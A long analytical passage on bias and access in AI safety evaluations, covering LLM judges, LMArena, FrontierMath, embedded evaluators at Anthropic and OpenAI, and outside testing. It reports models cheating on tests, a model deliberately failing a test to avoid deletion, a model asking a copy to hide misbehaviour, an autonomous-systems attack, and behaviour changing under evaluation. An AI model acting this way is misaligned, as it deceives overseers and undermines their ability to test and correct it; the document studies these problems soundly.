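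A model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. To separate this explanation from bias, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths, factual knowledge and programming problems with checkable answers. Strong models mostly preferred their own answers when those answers were correct. But when a strong model got a problem wrong, it still tended to choose its own answer over a correct one. Safety tests often focus on cases where a model went wrong, so a good average record as a judge is only limited evidence that a model will judge those cases fairly.

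*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) used human ratings to adjust for quality and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judges, overrated both their own answers and those of other models from the same company. A developer therefore can't avoid this bias by having one of its older models grade the new one. All these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and most measured the quality of answers rather than safety. Anthropic's comparison of Claude and GPT-5 as graders is closer to the question here, and it found no sign that Claude favoured itself.

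### A test by OpenAI that Anthropic's model won

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI tested models' ability to do paid work, not their safety. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which.

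Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first. Experts judged its work at least as good as a human professional's in 47.6% of cases, compared with about 39% for OpenAI's best entry, GPT-5. OpenAI's researchers attributed some of Claude's lead to its attractive formatting and layout, and found GPT-5 more accurate. That explanation may be correct, but OpenAI also had an incentive to look for one because its own model had lost. In December 2025, OpenAI used the same test to promote GPT-5.2, which matched or beat the professionals in 70.9% of cases.

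OpenAI's willingness to publish a comparison that its own model lost shows that developers don't hide every unfavourable result, but not how many they do hide. OpenAI also stood to gain from *GDPval* whichever model won, because the results supported its message that AI was becoming useful for professional work. A safety test in which its model came second would have brought it no such benefit.

### Private variants on LMArena

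Developers can also affect a ranking that somebody else runs. The website LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models using millions of votes. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The ranking measures people's preferences, not safety, but companies watch it closely and quote it in their announcements.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena had let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 from Meta before it released Llama 4. As in the best-of-five example, luck alone would inflate the top score among 27 equally good versions, by about 20 points if each rating had a standard error of 10 points. New votes after the release would gradually remove that inflation, but the company would still benefit from having chosen the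 version that LMArena's own voters liked most.

The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from LMArena, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. Developers can train models on this data to suit the voters' tastes. In one experiment, adding LMArena data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a related test.

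LMArena disputed the study, saying it contained factual errors and questionable analysis. It said that it had openly described its policy on testing unreleased models, that any developer could submit more versions, and that a company was not treated unfairly just because it submitted fewer than a rival. Several of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which sells competing models, so the critics also had an interest in the ranking.

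Meta also submitted a special sample. In April 2025 it announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. Meta mentioned in a note in the announcement that the version on the site was an "experimental" one optimised for conversation. This version differed from the one that people could download. After users noticed, LMArena added the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants and denied training its models on test questions. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for people to inspect and changed its rules.

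As with Qihoo 360's antivirus software, the tester had measured the sample accurately. Outsiders could expose the difference between the two versions because Meta had released the weights of the ordinary one. This would have been harder if Llama 4 had been available only through Meta's servers.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

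Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors. OpenAI agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch AI also prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not get.

The money gave OpenAI access to problems and solutions that its competitors lacked, and in a comparison that access matters more than the payment itself. Even without training on the problems, a company that can see them knows which skills to work on. The 50 withheld solutions offer some protection, because a model that had learned the other solutions should do noticeably worse on those 50 problems. But if a model solves about 25% of the problems, the standard error on a set of 50 is √(0.25 × 0.75/50), or 6 percentage points,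 so only a large advantage would be detectable.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of OpenAI's o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch AI said that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better set-up, and that the two tests had used different selections of problems. It did not accuse OpenAI of cheating. An OpenAI employee said that the released version was faster and better suited to everyday use than the one announced in December. Epoch AI had published a result unflattering to its own funder, but customers and rivals had seen the higher figure four months earlier.

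### What it would take to measure the gap

These cases show that bias is possible and that developers sometimes publish results against their own interest. To measure the typical bias, researchers would need developers and independent evaluators to compare the same versions of the same models. They would then treat the independent result as the true difference between the models. If a developer's test puts the developer's model 3 points ahead and the independent test puts it 1 point ahead, the estimated bias is 2 points.

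In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's models, but neither ran the other's tests. If both companies had run both sets of tests on all the models, readers could have separated the effect of who ran a test from the effect of the test itself. Readers would still have needed an independent standard for comparison, which an outside laboratory would have provided by running both sets too.

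In such a study, each team would need to send about 12,000 requests to each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of one percentage point, assuming that both models fail about 4% of the time and that each team draws its own prompts. Automated tests can send that many, but the result would cover only one pair of models and two teams. Independent evaluators also differ from one another, so researchers would need several of them to tell a developer's bias from ordinary disagreement between laboratories.

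The design also has to leave the teams some freedom. If every team used the same prompts, settings and graders, a developer would have little opportunity to favour its own model, and researchers might find no bias for that reason alone. They could have each team run the comparison twice, once with a fixed method and once with a method it chooses. They would also need each team to register its plans in advance and hand over all its results.

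## AI evaluators working inside the developer

Most of the comparisons described so far tested models that developers had already released. Some evaluators think this is too late to find the most serious dangers, and since September 2026 several have agreed to work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. They can see much more than an outsider can, but the developers decide what the evaluators may examine and have a say in what they publish.

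### The case for embedding

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is not enough:

- Companies often use a model internally long before they release it. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor.
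- Safety depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. An evaluator who has only the model can't check these.
- Models can show evaluation awareness, which means that they recognise a test and may behave differently because of it.

Evaluation awareness can also distort a comparison. Suppose two models each misbehave in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when they suspect a test. If, during an evaluation, model A suspects a test in 80% of tasks and model B in 40%, A will misbehave in 1% of tasks and B in 3%, although they are equally dangerous. An evaluator who could read records of staff's everyday use of the two models might find the true 5% for both.

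Apollo Research's main example is an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, so Apollo Research argues that testing that checkpoint could not have caught it. This is a good argument for testing earlier, but it does not show that evaluators working inside OpenAI would have noticed the danger. Resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, for example, saw signs of a leak but did not realise how serious it was.

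Evaluators can also test early versions of a model without working inside the company. Before the pilots, OpenAI had arranged for outsiders to test GPT-5 for scheming, hacking ability and skill at planning laboratory experiments, among other things. But evaluators learn little from that kind of access about how staff use a model or whether they follow the company's safety rules.

Anthropic says it wants the public to be able to hold it accountable, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore embeds evaluators who can see this information and tell the public what they conclude from it. Since readers can't check all the evidence themselves, they have to rely more on the evaluator's word than they would with an outsider whose tests anyone can repeat.

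Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes that evaluators check four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues building more advanced models. The claims are that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's controls, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it during internal use, and that monitors would detect any reasoning about it. In its principles for embedded evaluations, Apollo Research also warned that such evaluations could achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

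### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work includes attacking the models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

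Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The fee may be a smaller problem than Accenture's other business ties to Anthropic. Even if Accenture received Anthropic's whole $1 billion, that would be about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. Accenture is also a large customer of Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a report that Claude was unsafe could discourage its clients from buying those services.

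Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI in practice, but that knowledge comes from the same customer work that creates the conflict of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter says a developer should have no other significant business with an embedded evaluator, a condition Accenture does not appear to meet. Faculty could keep its evaluators separate from the consultants who sell Claude, much as Consumer Reports leaves licence sales to an outside firm, but Faculty's parent company would still benefit if Claude sold well.

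### METR at Anthropic

In October, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices. They have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and was in early discussions with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face distributes models that compete with Claude, so it could have a commercial reason to judge Claude too harshly.

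Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But the company can remove the evidence for them, as it did with much of METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

METR dealt with the redactions by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about what it meant overall. Redacting such ambiguous evidence does more damage, because another expert might have interpreted it differently.

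METR also reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. Anthropic gave METR the private version of the report and a lot of other non-public data, and again had the right to redact anything non-public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

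METR could therefore disagree publicly with the developer hosting it, at least on a question that did not change the overall verdict. METR published the disagreement in its own document on 5 November, more than two months after the August report, so people who relied on the report before then did not have it. A review before publication might have changed the developer's text, but readers would then need to know which changes the evaluator had requested and which the developer had refused.

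### OpenAI's promise and the dismissal of three researchers

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Ten days later, OpenAI published its principles for such work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Much of the work would involve checking OpenAI's safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks, based on specific claims that evidence can test. OpenAI also wanted assessors to test whether its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them.

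Under these principles, a developer would get time to fix a problem before the evaluator published it. This makes sense when an early report would help attackers. But if one developer fixes its model before publication and another does not, a comparison of the two reports would be unfair, even if both evaluators were equally strict.

By 9 October, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

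Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They gave their own version of events:

- Korbak had tried to follow the company's policies, but OpenAI was still developing them while the investigation was going on.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. Board members and executives knew about this work, and he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
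- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked OpenAI to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but OpenAI did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking information to the press. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded to the letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

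The researchers' letter doesn't show whether the dismissals were justified. To judge that, an outsider would need to see the policies that applied at the time, what the three had shared with other organisations, and OpenAI's evidence against them. But even if OpenAI had good reason to fire all three, its remaining staff may now be less willing to talk to evaluators. That matters because much of the value of being inside a company comes from employees who mention things an evaluator didn't know to ask about. The three researchers said that employees had to guess what conduct was acceptable, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

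Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit what outside evaluators could see. OpenAI did include METR in the programme it announced in November. The access it offered was narrower than Altman had promised, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

The letter also shows that people move easily from evaluators to developers. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. Such moves bring safety expertise into the company, but an evaluator's staff may also come to see the developer as a future employer, as some bank examiners see the banks they examine. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which generally limit how soon someone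 can move between an inspector and the company it inspects.

### The four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November: Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published unusually detailed terms for its pilot at OpenAI. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff would work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December to find out how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and gaming of the scoring system. They would have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' unedited reasoning. They would also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and documents from safety cases.

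OpenAI does not pay Transluce or its staff, but it covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

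If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but the foundation controls the company, so nobody outside OpenAI's structure has the final say.

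Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, using broader access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while hoping for better terms for the second. An auditor who wants next year's contract is under similar pressure, and an evaluator that wants access is under it even if it takes no money from the developer.

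Apollo Research had already worked with OpenAI on testing whether training can prevent scheming and on how models behave when they suspect they are being tested. In the new pilot, six people will spend four months assessing the four claims that Apollo Research proposed. They plan one report on what models are rewarded for in training and another on evaluations, internal use and whether monitors would detect subversion. OpenAI said it would provide selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, conversations with researchers, and computing power for independent tests.

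METR's work at OpenAI begins with the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. According to the OpenAI announcement, which Mowshowitz quoted, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within that run and with the access the two organisations have agreed on. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

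Goodfire's role is the least like an outside evaluator's. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but Goodfire may also hope for another such offer.

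### What OpenAI can keep out of a report

Accounts of the pilots differ on whether OpenAI can suppress unfavourable evidence, but Apollo Research's description of the terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, largely settles the question. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo Research's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo Research can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

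OpenAI can therefore try to keep unfavourable evidence out of the report if that evidence is also confidential. This condition limits OpenAI little, because most of what an embedded evaluator sees is confidential. For example, evidence that a monitor missed an attempt at sabotage might also reveal how the monitor works. OpenAI would then have both a legitimate and a self-interested reason to ask for its removal, and readers couldn't tell which had mattered more.

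Transluce's terms are similar. It has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report before release and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if any removals meaningfully affected its conclusions, and the board's committee will receive the full version.

Both sets of terms, like METR's at Anthropic, allow more redactions than the AI Evaluator Forum's letter would. They allow redaction of confidential or non-public information in general, even when publishing it would not do serious harm.

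OpenAI has more control over what evaluators publish from conversations with its employees. Apollo Research cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The confirmation requirement has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or out of date. Stiftung Warentest also lets makers check its measurements for errors, but a maker who disagrees cannot keep them out of the magazine.

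Suppose staff tell an evaluator ten reassuring facts and ten worrying ones, none of which the evaluator can establish independently. If the developer confirms nine of the reassuring facts but only five of the worrying ones, about 36% of the 14 facts in the report will be worrying, compared with 50% of those the evaluator heard. The evaluator can disclose that the developer declined to confirm six facts. Readers would then know that something was missing, whereas customers cannot tell whether a seller that publishes no results has any. But readers might not realise that five of the six missing facts were worrying.

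Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the main argument for embedding evaluators is the danger from models that a company uses before release. Its public report will cover released models, which are the ones customers would want to compare.

### Narrower access than an employee's

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees. Apollo Research's evaluators can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

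An employee can hardly report a problem discreetly if assessors must first inform the company. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list, and that they have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. It also said that embedded evaluation has no established standards and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

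Transluce, which is taking part in the programme, has said its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research had also said the terms of its pilot fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

In early December, Apollo Research complained publicly that its access was even narrower. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that this was a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Chen was also disappointed that Apollo Research was trying to influence the decision while the two organizations were still discussing it.

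OpenAI's announcement had promised "selected" models and checkpoints, which gave the company a lot of room to choose but implied more than one model. If Meinke's description of access to a single model is accurate, OpenAI provided less than the announcement led readers to expect. Chen's reply leaves open the possibility that OpenAI always planned to start small and expand later. Nightingale sided with Apollo Research and argued in a memo that the access was not enough to assess the claims in the pilot.

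A small calculation shows why the scope matters so much. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer's training contains a flaw that rewards subversion, and that such a flaw would affect two of 20 stages of training. An evaluator picks one stage at random, would certainly recognise the flaw, and finds nothing. The probability that the flaw exists somewhere falls only to

(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

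If the evaluator examined ten stages chosen at random and found nothing, the probability would fall to about 19%. If the developer chose the stages, finding nothing could be even weaker evidence. Readers can learn very little about whether a model is safe from a narrow assessment, even if it is honest and competent.

Apollo Research's complaint also shows that an evaluator's right to discuss the limits on its work has some value, because OpenAI had to defend its decision in public before the evaluation was finished. But Chen's irritation suggests that speaking up is risky when the developer still controls the evaluator's access. A less established evaluator, or one that badly needed the next project, might have accepted the narrower scope without complaint.

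### One developer at a time

None of these arrangements was set up to find out which company's models are safer. The evaluators are studying different questions with different material.

| Evaluator | Developer | Main subject | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | How models behave and whether safeguards work | Models and safeguards |
| METR | Anthropic | How much AI speeds up research, and the resulting risks | Private risk report and other internal data |
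| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developer's controls | Selected models, checkpoints and records |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour that tests and monitors missed | One large training run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models and selected tests |

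METR is the only evaluator in the table that works with both companies, so it is the best placed to compare them. But so far it is asking different questions about each. Even if it reported that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research quickly and that one OpenAI model misbehaved during training, readers could not tell which company posed the greater risk. Any difference in what the two companies let METR see or publish would make a comparison even harder.

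The assessments also tend to start from the developer's own claims and thresholds. METR checked whether Anthropic's models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and OpenAI wants assessors to check its safety cases. This is close to conformity assessment, except that the company being assessed wrote the requirement. Suppose one developer sets its threshold at a doubling of research speed and another at a tripling, and AI speeds up research 2.5 times at both. Two evaluators could then correctly report that the first developer had crossed its threshold and the second had not.

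Apollo Research's four claims could be a starting point for comparison if every developer had to defend them. Developers would still need to define the terms in the same way, since one might count only deliberate sabotage as subversion while another included any attempt to avoid monitoring. Evaluators would also need to search equally hard at each company. Otherwise, a developer with thorough records could look worse than one with few because its evaluator had more incidents to find.

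Reporting evaluators' conditions in a standard way would also help. Transluce plans to describe its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions for evaluations. If every embedded evaluator did the same, readers could at least see when one had much better access than another. They could not correct precisely for the difference, because nobody knows what the evaluator with less access would have found with more.

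Other evaluators also need to be able to repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. An embedded evaluator could make part of an assessment repeatable by running the same automated tests, under the same settings, on two developers' internal models. Interviews and internal documents would be much harder to compare, since a company with frank employees may appear to have more problems than one whose staff are afraid to talk.

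Even an evaluator with the same access to both companies would need permission to publish the results side by side. Terms like those for Transluce's pilot would bar it from publishing anything about models used only internally. If each developer could block publication of its own results, the one that expected to look worse would have a reason to do so.

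## Testing AI models without the developer's control

An evaluator who never asks a developer for special access doesn't have to negotiate terms or risk having that access withdrawn. Consumer testers get this freedom by buying products anonymously, and once they own a washing machine, they can examine every part of it. But someone who pays to use an AI model usually gets only its answers, because the model stays on the developer's servers.

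### Ordinary accounts and downloadable weights

With an ordinary account, a tester can send questions to the public service and record the answers. If the developer doesn't know whose account it is, it can't give the tester a special version like the one Qihoo 360 gave the antivirus laboratories. But the developer still runs the model, so it can see the questions, change the model during the test or close the account. It may also keep the questions and train later models on them, so a private set of questions may not stay private for long.

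Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model answers. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model on their own machines. The developer can't watch the test or take back the copy, so the tester can repeat the test on the same model years later. Testers without the hardware can pay a hosting company unconnected to the developer to run the model, though some hosts use compressed versions that perform slightly differently.

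### METR's tests with and without the company

METR lists 15 reports on models' ability to work autonomously, published between March 2023 and September 2026. It marks 12 as partnerships with the developer and three as having no company involvement. It takes no payment for this work, although companies have given it access and free use of their models.

The three reports produced without the developer's involvement cover models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. The table compares a test from one of them, METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), with a partnership test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) published in June. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by the minutes or hours a skilled person would need.

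| | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the model | Third-party host | OpenAI |
| Versions tested | The public one | The final one and a "railfree" one |
| Help from the developer | None | Set-up guide, answers to a questionnaire and reports of internal incidents |
| Approval of the report | None needed | OpenAI's communications and legal teams |
| Time horizon | 35 minutes | About 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating |

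With OpenAI's help, METR learned things that no customer could have found out. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the answer. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

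In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed the conclusions or tone of its evaluation, but warned readers not to treat it as robust formal oversight. METR had evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under similar terms in 2025.

Nobody could block METR's reports on DeepSeek's models, but METR had to work out for itself how to get the best performance from them. R1 had no built-in way to operate software tools, so METR devised a substitute. Less than a week of adjustments noticeably improved R1's performance on practice tasks, which suggests more work might have raised its score further. When METR tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025, it spent only about one workday adjusting its set-up for each, less than it had spent on some earlier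 models. In a test of dangerous abilities, such limited adjustment could make the Chinese models look safer than they are, even though METR had no reason to favour them.

The choice of tasks also affected the comparison. In March 2025, METR found R1 much worse than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In June, METR used a different set of tasks and measured a time horizon of 27 minutes for R1 and 29 for Claude, a gap far smaller than the margin of error.

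METR's two groups of reports cannot show how much a developer's involvement biases a test. The three reports produced without the developer's involvement all cover Chinese models with downloadable weights. The 12 produced in partnership with developers cover OpenAI and Anthropic models that customers can use only as a service, so any difference in the results could come from the models. A fairer study would test the same model twice, once with the developer's help and once through an ordinary account, with different staff running each test.

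### How limited access leads to errors

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that limited access causes evaluators to miss some dangerous abilities (false negatives) and overestimate others (false positives). The paper draws on earlier research and does not measure how often either error happens.

A cap on the number of requests can make testers miss a danger or report one wrongly. For example, if a model gives dangerous help once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester who can send only 500 requests has a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous help (0.999⁵⁰⁰), while one who can send 5,000 has a chance of less than 1%. Evaluators might also call a model dangerous if it completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. If a model can complete 40% of all such tasks, they will wrongly call it dangerous about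 24% of the time when they use 20 tasks, and about 3% of the time when they use 100.

Safeguards cause a different problem, because outsiders who test a public service are testing a model together with filters that block some requests and answers. Suppose that without filters, model A would help with 20% of hacking requests and model B with 5%. If A's filters stop 95% of this help and B's stop 60%, A's service will help with 1% of the requests and B's with 2%. An outsider testing the public services would correctly rank A as safer for ordinary use. But A would be four times as likely as B to help an attacker who got past the filters.

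Outsiders also rarely see a closed model's full reasoning. Developers often show customers only a summary or nothing, so a tester may not be able to tell whether a model was unable to do a task or chose not to. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test to avoid deletion. A tester who saw only the score would have wrongly reported that the model lacked the ability.

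A developer can also change a model without changing its name. If it tightens the model's filters after one laboratory's test, a second laboratory that repeats the test may get a different result, and neither will know why. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep access to old versions. The most serious limit on outside evaluators may be that, as ordinary customers, they can't test a model until it is on sale.

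Evaluators who do get early access often have little time to use it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR got an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release. Over 20 business days, however, the developer may change the model so much that the evaluator describes a version nobody will use.

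Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can question a model before release and receive basic information about it. At the highest, they can also retrain the model, examine its internal activity and read detailed records of its training and testing. An outsider with an ordinary account has less access than the lowest level provides. An outsider who downloads a model's weights can do nearly everything to the model that the highest level allows, but has none of the records.

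### Legal protection for testers

Many safety tests try to bypass a model's safeguards, which developers' terms of use typically forbid. A developer can close a tester's account for this even if it isn't trying to hide the results, because a tester's requests may be the same as a criminal's. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) notes that OpenAI bans accounts that show too many warning signs, and that it allows some sensitive hacking requests only from users it has vetted. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users to verify their identity. A tester who stays anonymous may therefore be unable to find out what the model can do.

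American testers also have to consider two federal laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy applies to people looking for security flaws, and it is less clear whether it covers someone testing a chatbot for deception or political bias. It also doesn't stop a company from suing a tester or closing their account.

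In 2024, hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and responsibly report what they find. That October, the Librarian of Congress, who can grant exemptions from section 1201, declined to exempt research on bias and other harmful output from generative AI. The Librarian's main reason was that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over accounts, not from section 1201. The next regular round of exemptions is due in 2027.

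For now, testers depend mostly on permission from the companies. Some companies offer rewards for finding particular flaws, such as OpenAI's bounty for ways to defeat its biology safeguards. These programmes let people test models legitimately, but only for the flaws the company chooses. They can also distort comparisons, because if one developer welcomes testers and another bans them, the public will probably hear about more failures from the first, even if its models are safer.

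### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness has become common in the newest models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

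The model may have considered the possibility without believing it, and the figure doesn't measure how often the model changed its behaviour as a result. Anthropic's own checks come closer to measuring this. In 43% of its audits of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a specific choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic did not report whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) criticised this omission in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

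Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. Earlier results from the UK institute, quoted by IAPS, showed that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and said so in 11% of interactions.

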